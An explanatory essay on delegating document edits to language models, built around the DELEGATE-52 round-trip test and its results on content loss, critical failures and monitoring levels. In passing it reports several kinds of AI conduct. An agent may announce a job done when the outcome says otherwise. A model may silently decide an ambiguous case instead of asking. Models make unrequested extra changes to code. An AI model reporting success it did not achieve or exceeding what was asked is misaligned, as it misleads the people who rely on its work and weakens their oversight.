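# Whether language models can be trusted with delegated work outside Python coding, and how much human checking they need

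## What delegation means and what is claimed about it

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. People ask these models questions through chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly give them whole tasks. For example, the treasurer of a small non-profit organisation keeps a ledger of the year's spending in one long text file, which lists the date, recipient, amount and purpose of each payment. Her board wants the expenses separated by category, so she gives the ledger to a model and asks for one file per category. She glances at the file names and forwards the files without reading them. If the model has put a travel refund under catering or dropped a digit from an amount, she will learn of the error only when someone else notices it.

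The example closely matches a real test. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models this job, using the real ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club, as one of many editing tasks from 52 professional fields. In April 2026 the three Microsoft researchers concluded that models were ready for delegated work in some fields, such as Python coding, but not in most others, and that users still had to watch them closely. How much work that would leave the treasurer depends on what "delegated", "ready" and "closely" mean.

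### Models, agents and harnesses

*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for people who build AI systems, defines a model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The model writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far.

A model without tools can correct one line of the ledger only by writing out the whole ledger again, including the hundreds of lines that nobody asked it to change. A word processor leaves those lines alone because it keeps the stored characters, but the model has no stored file to alter, only the old ledger in its prompt. It usually copies the lines faithfully. However, it generates each one afresh, and no mechanism guarantees that 1,480 will not come out as 1,840. The models in Laban and colleagues' main experiment worked this way.

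A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, files, instructions and checks. When the model outputs a request, in an agreed format, to open a file or run some code, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again, until the job ends. The model and harness together make an agent. Some practitioners use "harness" only for this loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while others, as Hugging Face notes, use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. Either way, two products built on the same model can behave quite differently.

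Tools change what can go wrong with the ledger. An agent that can run code may write a short program that copies each entry exactly into its new file, so the model only has to choose the category. This largely removes the risk of miscopying an amount, but not the risk of filing a hotel bill under "events". An agent that can run code won't necessarily use it this way, however. The harness that Laban and colleagues built for a side experiment could run code, but it also had a tool for overwriting a file with new text. A model that uses such a tool has to write everything out again.

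An agent's closing message also doesn't settle whether the job went well. People who test agents check the outcome, meaning the actual state of things at the end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that may finish with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The treasurer has only a message and some plausible file names, because she didn't open the files that contain the outcome.

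### Delegation, assistance and full automation

Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, asked product managers at Microsoft how they choose which tasks to delegate. The researchers define delegation as the decision to transfer rights and responsibilities for a task and its outcomes, and distinguish it from the use that follows. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also hold that delegating involves authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing a job into parts.

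That definition does not quite fit a model, because a model cannot be held accountable. If the files are wrong, the board will hold the treasurer responsible, even for errors she never saw. The subtitle of the study by Ulloa and colleagues is a quotation with the same message, that accountability "must not be delegated to non-human actors". The treasurer therefore delegates only the task and the discretion that goes with it.

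Users can easily underestimate how much discretion they give a model. The philosopher Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, sorts uses of language models by how much judgment the user hands over and how much control she keeps over the knowledge behind the result. In a chat window, a request to reformat dates looks much like a request to sort payments by category, but only the sorting requires someone to decide whether a dinner during a conference counts as travel. A human bookkeeper might ask the user. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, so the model may well choose a category without telling her. For Mühlhoff, a user who can no longer justify the result herself is close to "moral abdication".

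Assistance is different because the person reads each answer before acting on it herself. If the treasurer had asked which category a ferry ticket belongs in and then typed the entry, she would have had a chance to catch a bad answer. Under full automation, software sorts every payment as it arrives. Someone may be responsible for the system as a whole, but nobody requests or signs off on the filing of each payment. In a delegated workflow, which lies between the two, a person hands a model a series of tasks and relies on the results without checking each step. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification that followed the April paper, describes this as entrusting multi-step changes in important files to an AI system, with limited human verification between steps.

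Two well-known scales cover part of this subject. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades tasks from H1, which an agent can handle alone, to H5, which it cannot do without continuous human involvement. This scale measures how much human input a task needs, while delegation concerns how much it actually receives. A treasurer who is short of time can delegate an H4 task as easily as an H1 task.

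Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended. So if a product can run for an hour without interrupting anyone, that is not evidence that it does the work well.

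### Levels of monitoring

Monitoring is any checking of a model's work by a person. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. For someone in the treasurer's position there are four practical levels, from the most demanding to the least:

- Approving each step. The agent proposes a change and waits. She can stop an error before later steps build on it, provided she reads what she approves.
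- Reviewing the finished work. She lets the job run and then compares the new files with the old ledger. Nothing reaches the board unseen, but she has to find the errors in the complete result.
- Sampling. She checks some of the entries, or one job in five, and trusts the rest. Over time she learns roughly how often things go wrong. About the files she skipped she knows nothing in particular.
- Acting only on complaints. She looks when somebody objects. A volunteer whose refund has vanished will write to her; one who received it twice may not.

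The level of delegation in practice can differ from the stated level. In Feng and colleagues' "approver" category, agents contact the user only about obstacles and consequential actions. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will end up doing "meaningless rubber stamping". A treasurer who clicks "accept" forty times in a row without reading is in effect relying on complaints to reveal errors, whatever the software calls the arrangement.

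### The claim as an argument

Laban and colleagues address their conclusion to ordinary users. Models are ready for delegated workflows in some fields, Python coding being their example, and not in "other less common domains", and in general "users still need to closely monitor LLM systems as they operate". (LLM stands for large language model.) They add a warning against carrying trust over from one field to another: someone impressed by a model's Python should not infer that it can manage a ledger. The reasoning is spread over the paper. Put together, it runs like this:

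1. Whoever delegates without checking relies on the model to do what was asked and to leave the rest intact.
2. Models do this in Python, but not in most other fields.
3. Their errors are rare and hard to see, so an occasional glance misses them.

Therefore users must monitor the models closely.

The premise about reliance is nearly a truism, but the word "model" is doubtful because the treasurer relies on the whole agent. The harness can do some checking of its own. It might add up the new files, compare the total with the old ledger and send the job back if they differ. Microsoft similarly says in its clarification that production systems can limit the damage through verification loops and field-specific tools. Comparing totals would catch a lost payment or a changed amount, but not the refund filed under catering, because that error leaves the total unchanged. Good software therefore reduces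 how much the treasurer relies on the model, but only for errors that somebody anticipated.

The main empirical claim is the comparison between Python and other fields, which rests on DELEGATE-52, a test in which models repeatedly edit documents and then undo the edits. The phrase "less common domains" understates how much the comparison covers. The test includes some exotic file formats, but also accounting, recipes and calendars, and Python was the only field in which most of the models met the researchers' standard. The comparison is also the premise most likely to go out of date, because the newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026 and the researchers describe progress as rapid.

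The premise is that errors are both rare and hard to see, and each property makes them harder to catch. A glance would catch errors that were rare but obvious, and a careful look at a small sample would reveal errors that were subtle but frequent. Errors that are both rare and subtle escape the glance and, most of the time, the sample too. Laban and colleagues describe the damage as sparse but severe, meaning that many edits go through almost cleanly and an occasional one does a lot of harm. Early checks can therefore give false reassurance. Suppose one job in twenty goes wrong. A treasurer who carefully checks her first three jobs will find all three in order about six times out of seven, and may conclude that she can stop checking.

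The evidence that models make these errors is stronger than the evidence that people would overlook them. Severe damage should, if anything, be easier to spot. The researchers respond that a reader may notice missing content because it shortens the document, while wrong content leaves the document looking much the same. This is plausible and fits the ledger well, but it is an inference from the kind of error. The experiments tested models and did not test whether people would find the errors in a damaged file.

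Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion also requires that the errors do enough harm to justify the checking that would catch them. For a list of party guests, they may not. The advice also leaves "closely" undefined. The phrase "as they operate" suggests supervision during the work, close to approving each step. But a treasurer who approves each step is no longer delegating in the sense defined above, so on that reading the advice amounts to "do not delegate outside the few fields where models are ready". On a milder reading, she may delegate as much as she likes, as long as she reviews the finished files properly before anyone uses them. The milder version is easier to defend, because errors that a glance would miss are a reason for a full review, which she can do at the end. But she then loses the chance to stop an early error before later edits build on it, which matters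 more the longer the job runs.

### Three questions inside "ready"

When a manager says a new employee is ready to keep the books, she means several things at once. With language models, it helps to consider each one separately.

A model trusted with the ledger should keep every payment, with its amount and date unchanged. Its work should also meet a professional standard, with categories an accountant would accept and files that are usable as they stand. It should meet both requirements every month, including when the treasurer is on holiday and doesn't check.

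A model can pass on any one of these and fail on the others. If it returned the ledger untouched, it would preserve all the content but do none of the work. It could also sort the payments with excellent judgment but garble one of the amounts. People who build agents already make similar distinctions. Anthropic reports that Descript, a video-editing company, tests its editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. Anthropic treats consistency separately, and distinguishes an agent that succeeds at least once in several attempts from one that succeeds in all of them.

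Laban and colleagues use "ready" in a narrower sense than the manager does. A model is ready in a field if, after 20 interactions, the resulting document scores at least 98% for similarity to the original. This answers the question about survival. They say their score measures content preservation and not the quality of any individual edit, and Microsoft repeats that it did not include task completion or user satisfaction. The definition partly answers the question about consistency. Twenty interactions in a row are a real test of endurance, but the score for a field is an average over several documents, so one document can lose much more than 2% even when the average is 98%.

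The claim that models are not ready for ledgers is therefore more secure than the claim that they are ready for Python. A model that loses content is unfit for the treasurer's job, however good its categories, so a fair test of whether content survives can be enough to show that a model is not ready. Laban and colleagues set out to collect that evidence, and it is sufficient if their setup resembles the tools people use. But a model could pass such a test and still be unready in other ways that matter to the treasurer. If "ready" for Python means that a user can hand over programming work and rely on what comes back, the claim needs evidence that their test was not built to provide.

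## A test of whether models preserve documents through repeated edits

Checking an edit requires knowing what the correct result looks like. Laban and colleagues wanted to check many thousands of edits, including edits to crystallography files and textile patterns, which few people could judge by eye. Writing a correct answer for each edit would have been too expensive, so they chose edits that a second instruction can undo. If a model splits a ledger into several files and then merges them, the result should match the original ledger, and a program can compare the two. DELEGATE-52 strings such pairs of edits together and measures how much of the original document survives.

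The method comes from machine translation, where researchers have long had programs translate a text into another language and back, then compared the result with the original. Others later applied it to computer code, and Laban and colleagues extended it to long chains of edits in 52 fields.

### Documents, edits and distractions

The test consists of 310 work environments, about six for each field, with 2,125 editing tasks in total. Each environment contains one real document (the "seed document"), between 5 and 10 editing tasks to perform on it, and some other files unrelated to those tasks.

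To choose the fields, the researchers listed about 50 broad areas of work and looked in each for documents that professionals write in a specialised notation. They found more than 100 candidates and cut them to 52, favouring formats with a clear syntax and plenty of freely available examples. They sorted the fields into five groups: science and engineering, code and configuration, creative work and media, structured records such as accounting ledgers, and everyday documents such as calendars. They deliberately left out generic office documents, so the 52 fields cover a wide range of specialised text formats but are a less reliable guide to how models handle an ordinary memo or slide deck.

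Most seed documents come from GitHub, a website where people share code and other files. Each is between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, or a few printed pages. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, often a short word or part of one. The researchers wanted real content, so they avoided teaching examples. They also avoided famous texts, which a model might be able to restore from memory.

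To write the edits, they imagined who might work on each document and what those people would ask for. For an accounting ledger, they imagined an auditor, a grant writer and a board treasurer. Each edit has a forward instruction and a backward instruction, and the backward one must be able to restore everything. The forward edit also has to change existing content. Only adding a new section at the end would be a weak test, because the model could undo the edit by deleting that section.

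Many useful edits destroy information. For example, sorting a report's sections by topic loses their original order, and no later instruction could recover it. In such cases, the forward instruction also requires the model to record the old order in a small separate file. This lets the researchers include many edits that would otherwise be irreversible, but it makes some requests fussier than a real user's.

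An impossible edit would make every model score badly, so the researchers tested each pair of instructions five times with two models, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini. When both did poorly, the researchers looked for the cause. They fixed the scoring program if it had rejected a correct answer, and rewrote or deleted instructions that even a perfect model could not have reversed. If the models had made genuine mistakes, they kept the instructions as they were. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did much of the drafting and programming for the test, mainly in Python, while a human researcher reviewed the output and made the design decisions.

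The remaining one to five files in each folder are distractions. They total 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the model typically has to read about three times as much irrelevant text as relevant text. They cover a related subject, as neighbouring files in a real folder often do, but the researchers removed any that could interfere with an edit. Without the distractions, scores rise by a few points.

### The round trip

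Write *s* for the seed document and *M* for the model. The forward instruction *f* produces an edited version *t*, and the backward instruction *b* produces a reconstruction *ŝ*:

*t* = *M*(*s*; *f*)

*ŝ* = *M*(*t*; *b*)

score = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

The function "sim" measures similarity from 0 to 1, which the researchers report as a percentage. If the model makes no mistakes, *ŝ* has the same content as *s* and the score is 100%.

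With the Hack Club ledger, the forward instruction is to split the payments into separate files by expense category. The model receives the ledger, the distracting files and this instruction, and writes out the full text of every new file. Suppose it copies a payment of 1,480 into the travel file as 1,840. In a new session, the model receives the category files, again with distracting files, and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. It has no access to the original ledger and no record of having split it, so 1,840 looks like any other amount. The model copies the wrong figure into the merged ledger, and comparing that ledger with the original reveals the error.

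The reverse edit runs in a new session, so the model has to make a second edit and cannot return a remembered original. A human bookkeeper who had just split the ledger would remember doing it and could hand back the old copy. In comments for VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban said the models do not know whether a step is forward or backward, or anything about the test's overall design.

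Some mistakes don't lower the score. If the model puts a hotel bill in the file for events but copies the entry correctly, merging the files by date returns the bill to its proper place and the score stays at 100%. A model could also score 100% by ignoring both instructions and returning the document unchanged. To check how often models did this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify more than 12,000 individual steps, and it judged about 94% of them to be real attempts at all or part of the task.

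One round trip is two interactions, an interaction being one instruction and the model's response to it. The main experiment chains ten round trips, for 20 interactions in all. Each starts from whatever the previous one left behind:

*ŝ*₀ = *s*

*ŝ*ₖ = *M*(*M*(*ŝ*ₖ₋₁; *f*ₖ); *b*ₖ)

reconstruction score after 2*k* interactions = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ)

The model works on its own damaged output, but that output is always scored against the original document. A payment that disappears in the second round trip therefore lowers every later score, unless the model happens to add it back. The researchers shuffle the list of edits at the start and again each time it runs out. A ledger with seven edits would go through all seven, then three of them again.

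### Scoring a returned document

The comparison should respond to changes in content and ignore harmless changes in form. For each field, the researchers therefore prepared a parser, a program that turns text into structured data. A recipe, for example, becomes separate lists of ingredients (with quantities), steps and tips. The similarity function then compares the structured versions of the original and returned documents. VentureBeat reports that the team could reuse existing software libraries for 30 of the 52 fields.

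In the recipe score, ingredients count for 40%, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. The score goes down if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but stays the same if it becomes 0.2 kg, which is the same quantity. A comparison of the raw characters would penalize the change to 0.2 kg more, because it alters several characters while the change to 800 g alters only one.

The weights also limit how much one mistake can lower the score. In a recipe with ten equally weighted ingredients, each is worth four points out of a hundred, so quadrupling the butter would ruin the cake but still leave a score of at least 96%. Similarly, one wrong digit in a long ledger lowers the score only slightly, whether the error is ten dollars or ten thousand. The reconstruction score measures how much of the content has changed, so a user has to look at the document to judge how much the change matters.

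The researchers tested the scoring programs by deliberately damaging documents. If *K* of a document's *N* blocks, such as the entries in a ledger, are missing, the score must not exceed 1 − *K*/*N*. A ledger missing a tenth of its payments can thus score at most 90%. The researchers also required every seed document to score exactly 100% when compared with itself, and designed the programs to ignore trivial differences such as extra spaces or a different style of quotation mark.

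A parser can still miss some features of a document, and damage to those features does not lower the score, which then comes out too high. Building 52 parsers was worthwhile even so, because the general-purpose alternatives, including asking a language model to judge similarity, agreed only loosely with the parsers' scores.

### Results for 19 models

The researchers tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. None had tools in the main experiment. After 20 interactions, the models had lost about half of the document on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with a reconstruction score of 80.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. These three lost 25% on average, the figure most news reports repeated. GPT 4o finished with 14.7%.

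Converting the final scores into a loss per round trip makes them easier to compare. If a model keeps a fraction *r* of the content each time, *r*¹⁰ remains after ten round trips, so *r* is the tenth root of the final score.

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Equivalent loss per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT 5.4 (March 2026) | 71.5% | 3.3% |
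| GPT 5.2 (December 2025) | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT 5.1 (November 2025) | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT 4.1 (April 2025) | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT 4o (November 2024) | 14.7% | 17.4% |

Real losses are much more uneven than this, because a few bad round trips cause most of them. The final average of 80.9% therefore combines many documents that came back almost intact with some that were badly damaged.

In a later clarification, Microsoft put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34%. The ends of that range match the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2. The range is a fairer summary than 25% because it shows how much the choice of model matters, even among good ones released within a few months of each other.

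The differences would have been hard to see in a short test. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% and GPT 4.1, which is eleven months older, scored 88.9%, and a user might have found either acceptable. After ten, GPT 5.4 was 22 points ahead.

GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o and scored nearly five times as high, at 72% compared with 15%. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the scale if this pace continued. The right-hand column of the table shows that the loss per round trip fell by a factor of about five between the two models. To average 98% over all fields, a model would need a loss of about 0.2%, so as of March 2026 a larger reduction, by another factor of 16, was still needed.

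### Strong and weak fields

Python was the only field in which nearly all the models succeeded. Of the 19 models, 17 restored the files without meaningful loss, including some that did badly in other fields, and Microsoft reports an average degradation of less than 1%. But the Python documents were as short as the others, so the result applies to files of perhaps a few hundred lines, not to large programs spread over many files.

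No other field came close to such agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-performing model, met the researchers' standard of readiness, a score of at least 98%, in 11 of the 52 fields, or about one in five.

Besides Python, models did well with database schemas (which describe how a database organises its tables), files describing molecules, and records of chess games. They did badly with fiction, recipes, earnings statements, transit data and textile patterns. These results don't match how difficult the subjects are for people, since far more people can edit a recipe than a file describing a molecule.

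The researchers also compared the five groups of fields, using single round trips by GPT 5.2:

| Group | Average score after one round trip |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 97.3% |
| Code and configuration | 95.6% |
| Creative work and media | 94.4% |
| Structured records | 91.5% |
| Everyday documents | 89.9% |

Science and engineering scored higher than code, so the results do not divide simply into programming and everything else. GPT 5.2 lost less in documents with a lot of repetition, many numbers and dense punctuation, and more in documents that read like ordinary prose. These tendencies were statistically clear but small. The two strongest had an effect size of about 0.26 standard deviations, so "easy" and "hard" documents overlapped a great deal.

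The researchers advise users that models handle structured files better than natural language. This advice could mislead the treasurer. Her ledger lists dates and amounts in a fixed layout, but it belongs to the structured records, the second weakest group, which scored nearly three points below the creative documents. A regular layout helps a little on average, but it is not a reason to trust a model with a particular kind of record.

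These group scores also come from one model and a single round trip, so they are better for ranking the groups than for deciding whether any of them is ready. Still, the best group's average loss of 2.7% is more than ten times the readiness standard's limit.

### What the 98% threshold demands

A final score of 98% after ten round trips allows a loss of about 0.2% per trip if the loss is spread evenly, since 0.998¹⁰ is roughly 0.98. The threshold is therefore strict for each edit, even though it may seem fairly lenient for the final document. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall average corresponds to a loss of 2.1% per trip, about ten times as much as the threshold allows.

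The pass mark is rather lenient for a ledger. By the rule the researchers used to test their scoring programs, a ledger of 100 payments that loses three can score no more than 97%, and fails, but one that loses two can still pass. Few treasurers would call books ready for use if two payments had silently disappeared, though hardly anyone would mind two songs missing from a playlist of 100.

Laban and colleagues chose the 98% cutoff, and no calculation shows that it is the right one. They apply it to every field, although an error can do far more harm in some fields than in others. Their headline conclusion is about which fields are ready, so it matters how much the number of ready fields depends on this cutoff.

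Lowering the bar to 95% would allow a loss of about 0.5% per round trip, and lowering it to 90% would allow about 1%. Either change could add fields to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 but would not remove any. How many it would add depends on how the losses are spread across the other fields, which a count of "ready" fields doesn't show. If the 11 fields score around 99% and the average over all 52 is 80.9%, the other 41 must average about 76%. That is well below either bar, though some of them could score much higher. For example, if 20 of them scored 94%, the remaining 21 would average about 59%. The count would then stay at 11 with a bar of 95% and rise to 31, more than half the fields, with a bar of 90%.

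A good argument against setting the bar as low as 90% is that a field's score is an average over about six documents. To reach 98%, the six can lose no more than 12 points in total, so a single document that loses 13 fails the field even if the other five are perfect. The allowance rises to 30 points with a bar of 95% and to 60 with a bar of 90%. At 90%, a field could count as ready even though one document in six had lost more than half of its content. This is a realistic case because documents tend to lose content in large pieces, and a user who delegates without checking would not know whether hers was the damaged one.

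The verdict on any single field is somewhat uncertain, because with so few documents one bad run can move a field across the threshold. Another six ledgers might have produced a different result for accounting. The contrast between Python and the other fields is much more reliable, because 17 models agreed about Python and the average shortfall elsewhere is so large. Someone deciding whether to delegate work in a field should treat scores of 97% and 99% as much the same.

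### A small trial with images

The researchers also tried the method on six public-domain photographs from Wikipedia. They wrote six or seven pairs of edits for each photograph and ran nine image-generating models through up to 20 interactions. The edits included giving trees autumn colours, repainting a scene in the style of Van Gogh and replacing a chicken dish with salmon. The researchers told the models to change as little as possible beyond what the edit required.

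The results for images were far worse than for text. After a single round trip, the best model scored 63.2% on a scale that combines similarity of structure, colours and individual pixels. Turning a photograph grey scores between 60 and 80% on the same scale. After 20 interactions, the best models scored about 30%. Laban and colleagues concluded that image models are not ready for delegated work.

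Part of this loss was unavoidable because the image edits discarded information needed to reverse them, whereas the text edits had to preserve it. An instruction to turn autumn leaves back to a spring-like green does not specify the original shade. Similarly, a picture that shows only the salmon does not contain the details of the chicken it replaced, so even a skilled human retoucher could not restore the chicken exactly. The sharp drop after one round trip suggests that the models also altered parts of the pictures that they should have left alone, but a trial with six photographs cannot separate those errors from the effect of missing information. The image scores are therefore not directly comparable with the 70 to 80% that the best models reached with text.

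## How errors enter a document and accumulate

GPT 5.4's average score falls gradually, from 94.3% after one round trip to 89.3% after two and 71.5% after ten, but individual documents usually degrade suddenly. Most round trips preserve nearly all of the text, and then a single one loses or garbles a large part of it.

### Critical failures

A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more. In a ledger of 100 payments, it could mean that ten have disappeared. Across the 19 models that Laban and colleagues tested, critical failures account for most of the total loss, from 80.9% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for the weakest model. By the 20th interaction, 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one critical failure.

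The damage is therefore very unevenly spread. Gemini's runs lost an average of 22.2 points over ten round trips, counting every drop even if a later step recovered part of it. Critical failures accounted for 19.2 of those points. Since only 38.1% of the runs had a critical failure, those runs must have lost an average of about 50 points each to critical failures. Smaller errors accounted for the remaining 3 points or so per run.

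Smaller errors lower scores by similar amounts in strong and weak models, about 3 to 8 points per run across all 19. The better models score higher mainly because they have critical failures later and less often. The treasurer may therefore not see a gradual decline before a serious failure. Her ledger can stay almost intact through several edits and then lose a tenth of its content in the next.

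### Testing a constant risk

In the simplest model of such failures, every round trip carries the same risk, however many came before it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for agents working on 170 tasks, many of them in software, that the research organisation METR had assembled. In Ord's model, a task is a series of steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. Doubling the length of the task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes an hour's work half the time would complete two hours' work a quarter of the time.

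The same arithmetic applies to round trips. If each has a risk *p* of a critical failure, the share of runs with at least one after *n* round trips is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gemini had a critical failure in 6.5% of its first round trips. If that risk had stayed constant, about 49% of its runs (1 − 0.935¹⁰) would have had at least one critical failure after ten round trips. The observed figure was 38.1%.

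| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro, observed | Predicted from a constant 6.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| 10 | 38.1% | 48.9% |

The constant-risk model fits well for the first six round trips and poorly after that. Of the runs with no critical failure in the first six, about 9% had one in the last four, while the model predicts 24%. GPT 5.4's results fit less closely. Its risk of 13.9% in the first round trip, if constant, would lead to failure in 78% of runs within ten round trips, but only 55.2% failed.

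The most likely explanation is that some documents and edits are much harder than others. Suppose that half of the documents never have a critical failure and the other half have a 13% risk in every round trip. The average risk in the first round trip is then 6.5%, and about 38% of the documents have failed after ten. Both figures match what was observed. By the tenth round trip, the risk among the undamaged documents has fallen to about 3%, because most of the hard documents have already failed and the remaining ones are mostly easy.

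Failures probably depend on the edits as well as the documents. Each document has an average of seven or so edits, so the test typically starts repeating them around the eighth round trip, close to the point where Gemini's failures become rarer. A document still intact by then has already come through its riskiest edit. In a side experiment that repeated a single edit ten times, GPT 5.4 finished at about 87%, compared with 67% when the edits varied, although the two versions had scored almost the same after one round trip. If the treasurer's ledger has come through the same edit several times, she has some reason to trust that edit, but much less reason to trust a new one.

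The measured risk of failure can fall over the course of a job even if models do not become more reliable as they work. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data had found that the risk declined for every AI model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the same decline would appear if each task had a constant risk and the tasks differed only in difficulty. It could appear even if the risk rose during each task. Ord had raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote to the original paper.

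Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly. In the half-and-half example, two independent runs of the same document would both end in a critical failure for 28% of documents, compared with 14% if all documents carried the same risk. Without comparing repeated runs, we cannot tell from the averages how much of the decline comes from differences between documents, or which documents are high-risk.

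### The hardest edits

The researchers labelled each editing task with the operations it requires, such as sorting or numerical reasoning, and compared GPT 5.2's scores across nearly 15,000 single round trips. The model scored lowest on tasks that involve splitting and merging, second lowest on classification, and highest on manipulating short strings of text.

A plausible reason is that a model can handle local changes one passage at a time. To split a ledger, it has to assign every payment to a new file, and if it omits a payment, no gap is visible in any of the files. The treasurer's request to separate expenses by category combines splitting with classification, so it belongs to the hardest kind.

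These differences are small, however, and the analysis covers only one model. The correlation between splitting or merging and the score is −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so the type of edit is a weak guide to whether a particular job will go wrong. The number of operations in a request makes a more visible difference. Average scores fell from 94.0% for tasks with one operation to 82.6% for tasks with five, though few tasks in the test needed that many.

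### Document size, length of work and distraction

Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions of the test one at a time. To test the effect of document length, they shortened one long document from each of five fields, including accounting and calendars, to several lengths while keeping the same mix of entries. GPT 5.4 performed the same six edits on every version, without any distracting files. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4% on the versions of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

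The percentage score fell in longer documents, so each piece of content must have been at greater risk there. Having more content to get wrong would not lower the percentage by itself. If every payment had the same chance of being lost, a ledger of 1,000 payments would lose ten times as many as a ledger of 100, but the same percentage would survive.

Zhao found a similar effect in a more controlled experiment. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple calculations using lists of numbers in its prompt. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in 72% when 24 more steps followed the same 24. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the difference to the longer lists in the prompt. Material that a model needs only for later steps can thus cause errors in earlier ones.

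To study the effect of length, the researchers extended the test from 20 to 100 interactions by repeating the existing edits. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions and another 14 in the next 80, finishing at 58.7%. For all four models in this experiment, the decline slowed but did not stop. Because the edits were repeats, the slower decline may not carry over to a long job in which most requests are new.

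Including files in the prompt that the edits did not require also made the results worse. GPT 5.4 finished at 71.5% with these files and 77.8% without them. Users can easily avoid this problem by giving the model only the files it needs.

A short test would have missed most of these effects. After one round trip, the distracting files lowered GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points, and GPT 4.1 scored slightly higher with them. After ten, they lowered GPT 5.4's score by more than 6 points and GPT 4.1's by nearly 3. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document lowered scores by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. In the size experiment, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token versions after one round trip, 98.7% against 97.3%, but finished 19 points lower.

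A model seldom restores lost content by accident, so a slightly higher risk of losing content in each round trip adds up to a large difference over many. Critical failures are also uncommon in any single round trip, so a short test contains few of them and its result depends heavily on luck.

Short tests can mislead in the same way about which model to choose. After one round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs had had a critical failure, compared with 18.5% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. After ten, GPT 5 had the higher rate, at 71.5% compared with 61.3%. Microsoft likewise warns that strong results on short tasks may not guarantee dependable work over long ones.

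### Deletion and corruption

A document can lose content because entries are missing or because entries are present but wrong. Laban and colleagues call these deletion and corruption, and they estimated the share of each by counting entries. If the original has *N* entries and the returned document has *n*, then

coverage = *n*/*N*, up to a maximum of 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

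Suppose a ledger of 100 payments comes back with 95 entries and a score of 80%. Of the 20 points lost, 5 count as deletion and 15 as corruption.

In the 38 of 52 fields where the researchers could apply this method, weaker models mostly dropped content and stronger ones mostly altered it. Deletion explains 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22 to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

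Counting entries can mistake deletions for corruption. If a model drops five payments and invents five others, the number of entries stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. A separate analysis, which sorted individual failures by type, found a smaller difference between models, with deletions making up 28% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% of those of GPT 4o. Both analyses found a difference in the same direction. The sizes need not match, because one large deletion counts as a single failure but can account for much of the loss.

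Missing entries are easier to detect than altered ones. A treasurer who knows there should be 100 entries can discover missing payments by counting. If the model has swapped the recipients of two payments, the number of entries and the total are still right, and both lines look normal. She can find the error only by comparing the lines with the original or remembering who received what. As models improve, she should expect fewer damaged documents, but a quick look will reveal a smaller share of the damage.

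Newer models still make changes that nobody asked for. *When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026) tested models on faulty programs for which the smallest possible repair was known. GPT 5.5, in its "High" setting, repaired 82% of the programs at the first attempt but made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. Some models added checks or reorganised calculations that already worked. Someone has to read such changes to find out whether they are harmless.

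Models can also make the opposite error and leave something unchanged that should have changed. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models that alter one fact in a scientific manuscript also correct the statements that depend on it. Even the best system missed about 30% of the hard cases, in which the connection is implicit or freely worded. In the treasurer's files, correcting a payment might falsify a note such as "the venue was our largest expense". A round trip would not reveal this error, because undoing the correction makes the note true again.

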